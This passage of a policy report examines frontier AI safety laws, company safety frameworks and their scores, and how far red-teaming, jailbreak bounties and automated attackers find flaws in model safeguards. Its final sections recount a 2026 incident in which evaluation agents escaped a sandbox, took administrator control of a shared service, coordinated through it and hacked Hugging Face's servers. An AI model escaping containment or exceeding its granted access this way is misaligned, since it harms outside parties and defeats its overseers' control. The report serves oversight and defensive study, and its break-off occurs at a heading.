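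The Illinois law requires audits only of companies that earn more than $500 million a year, which weakens the objection about cost that Khan makes in comparing audit and evaluation requirements to a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier tier. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be about 1% of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered, and far less for OpenAI or Google. The greater burden may be on staff time, since the people who can explain a frontier model to an auditor are often the ones working on its safety.

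Khan raises the possibility of using government assessors instead of private auditors. With roughly five frontier laboratories in the country, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new auditing industry. They wouldn't depend on developers for their fees, but the government would need to hire and keep people with rare skills. Hyperdimensional's description of CAISI suggests that this would be difficult in the near term.

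Companies also worry about following different rules in every state, though the differences are manageable for now. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws substantially harmonised and argues that they already form a national standard in practice. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three deadlines, though it must file with several offices. It can also follow Illinois's audit rule without breaking California's law. Compliance could become harder if New York's regulator adds requirements or more states write their own definitions.

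Even Pritzker would rather have a national law. Before signing, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," the Daily Herald reported. The Trump administration has been hostile to state rules. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

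Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before federal standards and assessors are ready, developers could go several years without either state or federal requirements. Illinois's act contains a sensible way to avoid this. It lets a developer comply by following a designated federal law or standard, but only if the federal requirements for incident reports and independent audits are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Congress could adopt the same principle and leave each state duty in place until its federal equivalent is working.

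## Where do the regimes differ in practice?

California, New York and Illinois mostly require a developer to send or publish documents on time. The EU's Code of Practice can also require it to retest a model after release. The differences are easiest to see by following one release for a year.

### Twelve months with Heron

Suppose that Heron's developer releases the model in the EU and the three states on 1 March 2028, and that the laws and the Code have not changed since December 2026. The developer trained Heron with more than 10²⁶ calculations, has earned over $500 million every year since 2025 and has signed the Code. The states can share rows in the table because their laws are very similar apart from the Illinois audit (DLA Piper, 2026).

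| When | What falls due | Where | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Full risk assessment, including attacks on the safeguards and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | EU | Trigger |
| 1 March 2028 | Model Report to the AI Office (most of it may follow by 22 March in some cases) | EU | Trigger |
| 1 March | Public report summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | All three states | Trigger |
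| Every three months, or as agreed | Confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | All three states | Calendar |
| By 1 September | New full assessment and updated Model Report, with exceptions | EU | Calendar |
| Every six months | Check of who and what can use the weights | EU | Calendar |
| Once in the year | Review of the framework and, in the EU, of whether the company followed it | EU and all three states | Calendar |
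| During 2028 | Hire an independent auditor | Illinois | Calendar |
| No date | Auditor completes the report | Illinois | Unspecified |
| Within 30 days of receiving that report | Publish a summary and a redacted copy | Illinois | Trigger |
| Around January 2029 | Renew the disclosure statement | New York | Calendar |
| No date | Red-teaming of company security; tests by outside evaluators after release | EU | Unspecified |

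After Heron's release, these rules set only one deadline for testing it again, 1 September. The developer can skip that test if nothing relevant about Heron has changed, but it added shared folders three weeks after release, and these might count as a relevant change because they gave Heron more files to work with. No row in the table contains a penetration test.

The Illinois audit may come too late to affect this release. A developer that hires its auditor in December 2028 might not receive the report until well into 2029, when Heron could already have a successor.

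New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the New York State Legislature's text, the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. Filing it late could therefore make it unlawful to offer Heron in New York, whereas missing a security test would at most lead to a fine, and only if the developer's framework had promised the test.

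### What the companies' own frameworks would add

If Heron's developer had adopted Anthropic's or OpenAI's current framework, it would have to do more than the laws require. The table covers the case where Heron has reached each company's threshold for help with weapons.

| Framework | Addition | Cadence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two to four Risk Reports during the year | Calendar |
| Anthropic | Analysis of Heron's risks, if it is significantly more capable than models already covered | Trigger |
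| Anthropic | Red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence against jailbreaks, "continually" | Unspecified |
| Anthropic | Outside review of compliance with procedure, roughly once a year | Calendar |
| OpenAI | Automated capability tests before release | Trigger |
| OpenAI | Expert red-teaming of capabilities, if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | Trigger |
| OpenAI | Measurement of how well the safeguards work | Trigger |
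| OpenAI | Penetration tests and "regular" independent security audits | Unspecified |
| OpenAI | Outside visits under ISO 27001 | Calendar |

Anthropic's framework would help the public more during the year, because its Risk Reports are public and the states' quarterly summaries are not. OpenAI's is more explicit about checking company security. The firm commitments that the frameworks add to the states' requirements would be legally binding, because all three states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Both companies will probably have revised their frameworks by 2028.

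### A safeguard fails in July

Suppose on Monday 10 July somebody posts the nerve-agent jailbreak on a public forum, and the developer finds from its logs that dozens of accounts have used it successfully. Which reports the developer must file depends on what the users do with the answers.

| Duty | Nobody is hurt | Three people die | Sixty people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassess Heron's risks (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
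| Report the incident to the AI Office | No | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Report the incident to California | No | Probably not | Within 15 days |
| Report the incident to New York and Illinois | No | Probably not | Within 72 hours |
| Bring the Illinois audit forward | No | No | No |

The EU's reassessment is the only duty in the table that applies before anyone is hurt. A working jailbreak for chemical weapons would materially undermine the developer's reasons for accepting the risk, so the developer would have to test Heron again and update the Model Report. If the risk were now unacceptable under the developer's own criteria, it would have to restrict or withdraw the model. The jailbreak could also bring forward the developer's yearly framework assessment.

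The states' rows look odd because misuse by a person counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Three deaths probably fall short, though the wording leaves room for argument. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so the developer might have no duty under these acts to warn a state that a poisoner was still at large. The acts also exclude harm from publicly available information from catastrophic risk, so even after 60 deaths the developer could argue that the same information was available elsewhere.

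The developer's reporting duty also depends on how it makes the repair. It owes the states a new public report if it retrains Heron and releases a substantially modified version, but probably not if it only adjusts the classifier. Under the New York text, each developer explains in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report, so it has some control over this duty too.

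The companies' own frameworks would add little at this point. The developer would continue red-teaming under Anthropic's framework and update its report to European regulators under OpenAI's. Neither would lead to an earlier penetration test or outside review.

The quarterly summaries, New York's renewal date and the Illinois audit would not change. The Illinois auditor may not examine the incident report at all, because the audit in the Illinois General Assembly's text covers the section on frameworks and public reports, and the incident deadlines are in another section. The auditor would have to review the developer's response only to the extent that the developer made commitments about it in its framework.

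The public would learn little from the states, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2028, New York's AI office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and Illinois must start doing the same by January 2029. Neither state's text requires anyone to publish the yearly reports.

### Scoring the frameworks

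Several groups have tried to compare frameworks systematically. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI drew 65 criteria from older high-risk industries and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers initially scored each company on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others checked the results. Commitments worded as "may consider" scored lower than those worded as "will".

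The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best clause from any company for each criterion would score 54%. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by adopting one another's best clauses, though even the combined framework would fall well short of the standard.

The results on testing were uneven:

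- Anthropic scored 100% for how often it tests capabilities, because it set both a time limit and a limit based on computing power. Seven companies scored 10% or less.
- Only OpenAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, described any outside process for verifying safeguards against misuse. Each scored 25%, because the process was optional.
- No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.
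- All twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

On external audit, G42 scored 90% because it promised a yearly outside check of compliance. Anthropic scored 75%, since its yearly review covers only procedure, and OpenAI scored 50%. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. A company has an obvious advantage when its advisers later grade it, though this doesn't make G42's score wrong.

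The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, overall scores ranged from 0.33 (F) for Mistral to 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic.

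The reviewers found that no company had put the flagship model under assessment through a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. They also found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, which the reviewers thought limited the testers' independence. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely before outside testers finished their work.

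In the table, percentages come from Stelling and colleagues and letters from the Future of Life Institute. The institute didn't grade G42 or Microsoft.

| Company | Framework overall | External audit | Internal audit | Index overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 25% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 0% | C | C+ | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 90% | 25% | – | – | – |
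| Meta | 21% | 10% | 0% | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% | C | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 50% | – | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% | F | D- | D |

### How far to trust the scores

Small differences in score mean very little, because they depend on how the groups are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI in the first column only because it did much better on governance, which counts for a quarter of the total. If governance counted for less than about 19% and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. If governance were excluded, G42 would fall from third to fifth. The letter grades are no more exact, since the institute's table gives OpenAI a C and its text gives a C+ for the same score of 2.28.

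The studies also disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework contains firmer promises about modelling threats and monitoring released models. The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead, partly because its reviewers also considered testing and research. Both rankings can be right because they measure different things. The studies' agreement elsewhere, including on the top two, is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence.

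A score for published text doesn't measure whether a company keeps its word. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also graded whether a process exists on paper, not whether it works. In the example, Heron's developer would have scored the same on 11 July as on 9 July. The institute does consider incidents, but it relies mainly on what companies disclose. Companies rarely publish how much they invest in protecting model weights, so the institute couldn't assess this, and a company with excellent penetration testing gets no credit for it.

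Scoring the text of frameworks works better for detecting when a company weakens a promise. Two companies revised their frameworks during the SaferAI study. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases through red-teaming, but later said that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Neither company clearly justified the change.

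Both studies are partly out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic's perfect score for test frequency depends on a schedule in that version. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Anthropic issued version 3.4 and before either Anthropic or OpenAI announced its embedded assessors. The reviewer who complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" therefore did not take into account METR's six employees there.

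## How well does red-teaming find dangerous flaws?

Skilled red-teamers usually find a way past a frontier model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes and sometimes after days of work. A test that finds no flaw is weaker evidence than one that does, because another team, or the same team with another week, may succeed. The best-documented tests are for universal jailbreaks in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, so they provide little evidence of how well red-teaming finds other dangers.

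### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The answers the institute extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The institute measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long an expert takes to defeat them. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the later one, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. This comparison rests on one test of each system, and the ten-minute result depended on the weakness already being public, so the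 40-fold increase does not establish a general rate of progress.

Some other recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The time needed to find a jailbreak also varies by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's findings, Davies (2025) puts it at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Heron's developer would therefore learn little about its chemical safeguards from a good result on biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most.

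Safeguards against cyberattacks have also failed. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch.

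The research group FAR.AI measures how much a jailbreak costs instead of how long it takes. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models under identical conditions by trying to get their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

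FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to reconcile with the institute's, since a few hours of an expert's time normally cost far less than $14,000. OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks before launch, which may explain the difference. The testers may also have had different skills, access or definitions of success. Someone who saw only FAR.AI's figure would not know that another team had jailbroken the model in every round before its release.

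### The bounty that nobody won

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of a large red-teaming exercise, in which Anthropic offered a bounty for breaking an early version of its classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the full reward, a participant needed a single jailbreak that produced answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports, none of which met this standard.

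The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which would have made it useless as a product. A classifier that strict will also stop many attacks, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate.

The absence of successes also depended on the pass mark. Nine reports answered at least seven of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, so a pass mark of seven would have produced nine successes. Sharma and colleagues believe the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automated grader and were less useful than their scores suggest. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions.

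One report seemed to succeed, but staff traced it to a programming error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count it as a failure of the classifier. But an attacker would not care which component had failed, so a red team hired to test the whole product should count such a flaw.

Partial success may be much less useful to an attacker than it sounds. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of their reports. Sharma and colleagues use that figure in a simple model where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each step of a process and otherwise gets partial help. The chance of getting detailed help with every step of a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker who already knows how to do seven of the steps has a 22% chance of getting detailed help with the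 other three. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its demonstration system for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

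The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, when it would normally have tried to fix them. But a real attacker can spend more than a week trying to get past the classifiers.

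### Did later classifiers do better?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four Anthropic systems, starting with the company's previous generation of classifiers. Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers call an attack a high-risk flaw if it gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the table, a universal jailbreak is an attack that gets answers this detailed to all eight.

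| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version, in which a cheap classifier refers suspicious conversations to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty, but experts working outside it found some |
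| Production version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust of the four. The figures suggest the same, but the numbers of flaws are small. If the production version were exactly as weak as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time and no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but one tester with a good idea may find several flaws, which makes a lucky clean result more likely. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards for the two-stage version, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

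There is stronger evidence that the classifiers have become more practical. The production version flagged 0.05% of requests in a month of live traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype.

The two-stage version is the clearest example of why finding no flaws in testing doesn't prove there are none. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found one, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

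### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose every attack on Heron has the same probability *p* of working, and the result of one attack doesn't affect the others. The probability that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate still reasonably consistent with *n* failures, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when *n* is large, the answer is close to 3/*n*.

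After 300 failed attacks and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If 1% of attacks succeeded, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. Heron's developer could reasonably say that fewer than one in a hundred such attacks would succeed, but not that none would. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would need 3,000 attempts without a success.

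The assumption behind this calculation fails when attackers adapt. A person who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the 300th attempt than on the first. Anthropic's public challenge shows how misleading the bound can be. Participants held more than 300,000 chats during the week, and nobody completed the challenge in the first five days. If the chats were spread evenly, about 214,000 took place in those five days, which would put the success rate below one in 71,000. In the last two days, four participants completed the challenge in about 86,000 chats, or one per 21,000. Many of the earlier failures were probably steps towards the later successes.

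Counting people instead of attempts avoids part of this problem, because everything one person tries and learns then counts as a single trial. None of the 183 active bounty participants found a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound is 3/183, or about 1.6%. If 1,000 similar people spent a similar amount of time on the same system, as many as 16 might succeed. This calculation still assumes that future attackers resemble the participants, so it doesn't cover a state laboratory with a large staff or a person who has just read about a new technique.

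### What did both teams miss?

A developer can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams test the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in Heron and the other finds 15, with five flaws on both lists. Together they have found 30 different flaws. The team with 15 found five of the other team's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the model, there must be 60 in total:

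20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Thirty flaws would then remain unfound. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It depends on several assumptions:

- The teams work independently. If they swap notes, they will find more of the same flaws and the estimate will be too low.
- All flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will notice the obvious ones, which also makes the estimate too low.
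- The teams look for the same kinds of flaw. A team of chemists and a team of programmers may have almost nothing in common, which makes the estimate too high.
- The model and its safeguards stay the same during both tests.
- The developer can tell when two reports describe the same flaw, which is hard with jailbreaks.

The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. With four flaws in common it would be 75, with six it would be 50, and with none it would be undefined. Heron's developer should treat the 60 as a rough warning. If the teams have similar skills, the true number of dangerous flaws is more likely to be higher than lower, because the flaws that neither team has found tend to be hard to find.

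Anthropic and OpenAI receive reports from their own staff, bounty participants and outside institutes, so they could make such estimates. Anthropic aims for its internal red team to outperform its bounty participants, and checking whether it does would be a good opportunity to make one. Comparing the flaws each group found would show the company which group found more and give it a rough idea of what both missed.

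### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Developers often test safeguards with a fixed set of attacks. This takes little effort, and every model faces the same test. But fixed attacks don't change when a safeguard blocks them, so these tests tend to make safeguards look stronger than they are.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that improved classifiers cut the success rate of about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues also found that no single technique in their automated test got answers to all ten questions. Within days of those results, human participants found a universal jailbreak for the public demonstration system. Anthropic doesn't state that the two systems were identical, but both used the new method to guard against questions about chemical weapons.

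Automated attackers also do better when they can adapt. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most of the attacks and blocked nearly all those that used a fixed disguise. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised their approach after each attempt.

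OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with fixed sets of prompts and tests with adaptive attackers. OpenAI took half the prompts in the fixed sets from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training, which is a better test than repeating attacks Astra was trained against. In a separate test, automated attackers could adjust their strategy over several messages, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. This criterion is closer to the real problem, because an attacker needs only one attempt to work. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts has a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

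Fixed sets can also exaggerate progress between models. OpenAI warns that its older models score badly on these sets partly because attackers designed the prompts to break those models. The same problem may affect a comparison OpenAI published two days earlier, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI built that set from attacks that had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra had an advantage.

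### Automated attackers

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for making its opponents fail. The opponents earned rewards for resisting and completing their original tasks, so GPT-Red had to keep finding stronger attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

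OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on prompt injection. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

The gap is large, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on its own copy of an existing contest and against a model that was already several generations old. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many attempts or hours each side had. If one working attack was enough to win a scenario, a program that could try far more often would have won more scenarios even if its individual attempts were no better than a person's.

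Automation still has the advantage of speed, and attackers can use it too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that relied only on people typing prompts would be preparing for slower attacks than it may face.

GPT-Red has also attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the live machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, made the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. This test is better evidence than a benchmark score because the attacker had incomplete knowledge of the system and the failure had a visible result.

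OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure measures resistance to one type of attack from one attacker. The UK institute's testers broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before launch. They used jailbreaks, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's, but they show that a nearly perfect score against an attacker the model was trained on reveals little about its other weaknesses. OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red alongside human and outside red-teamers. People still need to decide which harms GPT-Red should look for, because it is rewarded only for failures its designers have defined.

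### Does longer or more frequent testing find more?

Longer testing probably finds more flaws. Nobody completed Anthropic's public challenge until the sixth day. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks for the previous generation of classifiers estimated that these took them 27 hours on average, and the one found for the next generation took 100 hours. A tester hired for two working days would probably have stopped too soon in either case. But the late successes in the challenge may also be due to the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day, which may have attracted better participants or more effort.

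In the test of the production version, testers found one high-risk flaw in a total of about 1,736 hours. If every hour of testing were equally productive, a 40-hour test would have had about a 2% chance of finding such a flaw, and the developer would have needed about 5,200 hours for a 95% chance. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on a single flaw.

Some testers are also far more productive per hour than others. The person who found that flaw needed only 30 hours, while the other testers spent about 1,700 hours without finding any. The experts who broke the two-stage version succeeded where a large bounty had failed. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by hiring a few unusually good testers than by paying ordinary ones for more hours, though no experiment here compares the two.

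None of these studies isolates the effect of testing frequency. The repeated tests of GPT-5.6 come closest, since each round before launch produced more universal jailbreaks. However, OpenAI was also fixing the weaknesses behind reported attacks, so later rounds may have tested different safeguards. Each extra round also added testing hours. To separate the effect of frequency from that of total hours, researchers could give matched teams the same product and the same number of hours, with one team testing in a single block and the other in short monthly sessions.

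Frequent testing has an advantage for a product that keeps changing, as Heron did when its developer added shared folders. One long test might work better for a product that stays the same, because testers could build on their earlier attempts without interruption.

### Finding a flaw and repairing it

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has fixed the flaws that red-teamers found. After the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. According to The Decoder, the institute could not check how well the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

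When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it tried to make its repairs for reported jailbreaks cover variants as well. After someone reported a jailbreak, a language model would generate many similar attacks, which Anthropic would use to train a classifier. It aimed to do this within days or weeks, depending on the severity of the threat. Anthropic found in its research that the method greatly reduced the success of similar attacks but had a smaller effect on unfamiliar ones. This fits the experience with GPT-5.6, where OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

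A fix can also stop working when engineers update the model or its classifiers. OpenAI checks for this with regression tests, which rerun every jailbreak from its earlier testing periods on the new version. These tests are essential, but they can detect only known flaws that have returned.

OpenAI has published some evidence that repairs can work. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. These attacks succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, though a persistent attacker could still get through.

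The most convincing test of a repair would be for the person who found the flaw to attack the released version again, with at least as much time as before. If Heron's developer trained its classifier to recognise the notation the chemist used, a regression test would show that her original jailbreak no longer worked, but the developer would learn more by paying her to spend another week looking for a different one.

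## Did security testing prevent the containment failures of 2026?

Security testing did not prevent the best-documented escape of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that the company had tested and approved, then hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May. Testing may have prevented other escapes, but companies rarely publish failed break-outs, so the known incidents are better evidence of what the tests missed than of how often they work.

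### The July breach

OpenAI measures how well a model can hack by giving it tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model's actions away from real systems. The company turns off some safeguards during these tests. In July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to the research model.

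The boundary between the sandbox and the internet failed. The sandbox depended on a shared internal service that supplied software. Agents used this service to get out and as a message board, and some of them looked for answers to their tasks on other companies' systems. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems, and told the public a day later (OpenAI, 2026). It disclosed this quickly once it knew, but nine days had passed since its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

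Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance |
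| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents misusing the shared service | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of the service | Staff took it offline and made repairs; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems | Staff stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

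On 27 June the alarm worked and the responders correctly identified what was happening, but they let the evaluation continue. A better test of the sandbox would not have changed that decision. OpenAI needed a rule to stop the run when an agent crosses a boundary, and someone on duty with the authority to apply it.

The repairs in early July illustrate why a retest should look for new weaknesses. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another the day after evaluations resumed. OpenAI's account of those days describes repairs but no new breakout test before it restarted the evaluations.

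### Who investigated

OpenAI asked CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its findings, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour. The nonprofits published 91 pages. However, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

That week includes the break-in, but not the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June, the repairs or the eventual discovery. Much of the public evidence about whether OpenAI's checks worked therefore comes from OpenAI. Its report is more credible because it includes some embarrassing facts, such as the advice to let the evaluation continue. An independent investigator with access to the earlier records could establish why staff gave that advice and what they told their managers.

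### Did the promised tests cover the sandbox?

Two months before the breach, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that it validated its security controls through penetration tests, certification and other assessments, and that it ran models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default" (limited outward connections). The framework lists the sandboxes among its measures against insider threats, after staff screening and training.

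The public record doesn't show whether penetration testers or certification auditors examined the research and evaluation environments. The framework doesn't specify the scope of those checks. In August, OpenAI said that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but it didn't say who had done so or whether anyone had tried to break out. The phrase could reasonably describe an engineer's check that the network settings matched the design. Certificates don't show that auditors examined these environments either, because a company chooses which systems its certificates cover.

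The framework also gives limited coverage to models like the one behind most of the breach. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The Preparedness Framework goes further for models at the Critical threshold, for which OpenAI requires safeguards during development regardless of its release plans.

The sentence about restricted connections was probably accurate when OpenAI published it, since the sandbox did limit them. But it did not specify what the sandbox could withstand, so a customer reading it in May could not tell whether the sandbox would hold against a careless program or against hundreds of capable agents working together.

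### What a penetration tester might have noticed

A conventional penetration test might well have missed the flaws the agents used. Some were previously unknown weaknesses in another company's software, and the agents combined several of them. According to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, about 700 agents were involved. Few companies could hire enough people to match that effort.

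But a tester could have seen a problem with the design without finding those exact flaws. Many workloads shared one service and the same login details, and the service could reach the internet. Someone looking at a diagram of the system could have asked what would happen if an agent took over the service.

Many penetration tests start outside the company and look for a way in, but the agents were already inside and had legitimate access to the shared service. If Heron's developer hired testers to attack its website and cloud accounts, they could do excellent work without trying to escape the sandbox where the developer evaluates new models.

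A security tester would also have had little reason to examine the tasks. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents with no legitimate solution kept trying riskier approaches. Without changing the network, OpenAI could have reduced the pressure to escape by removing impossible tasks or rewarding agents for stopping.

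### The monitors that weren't running

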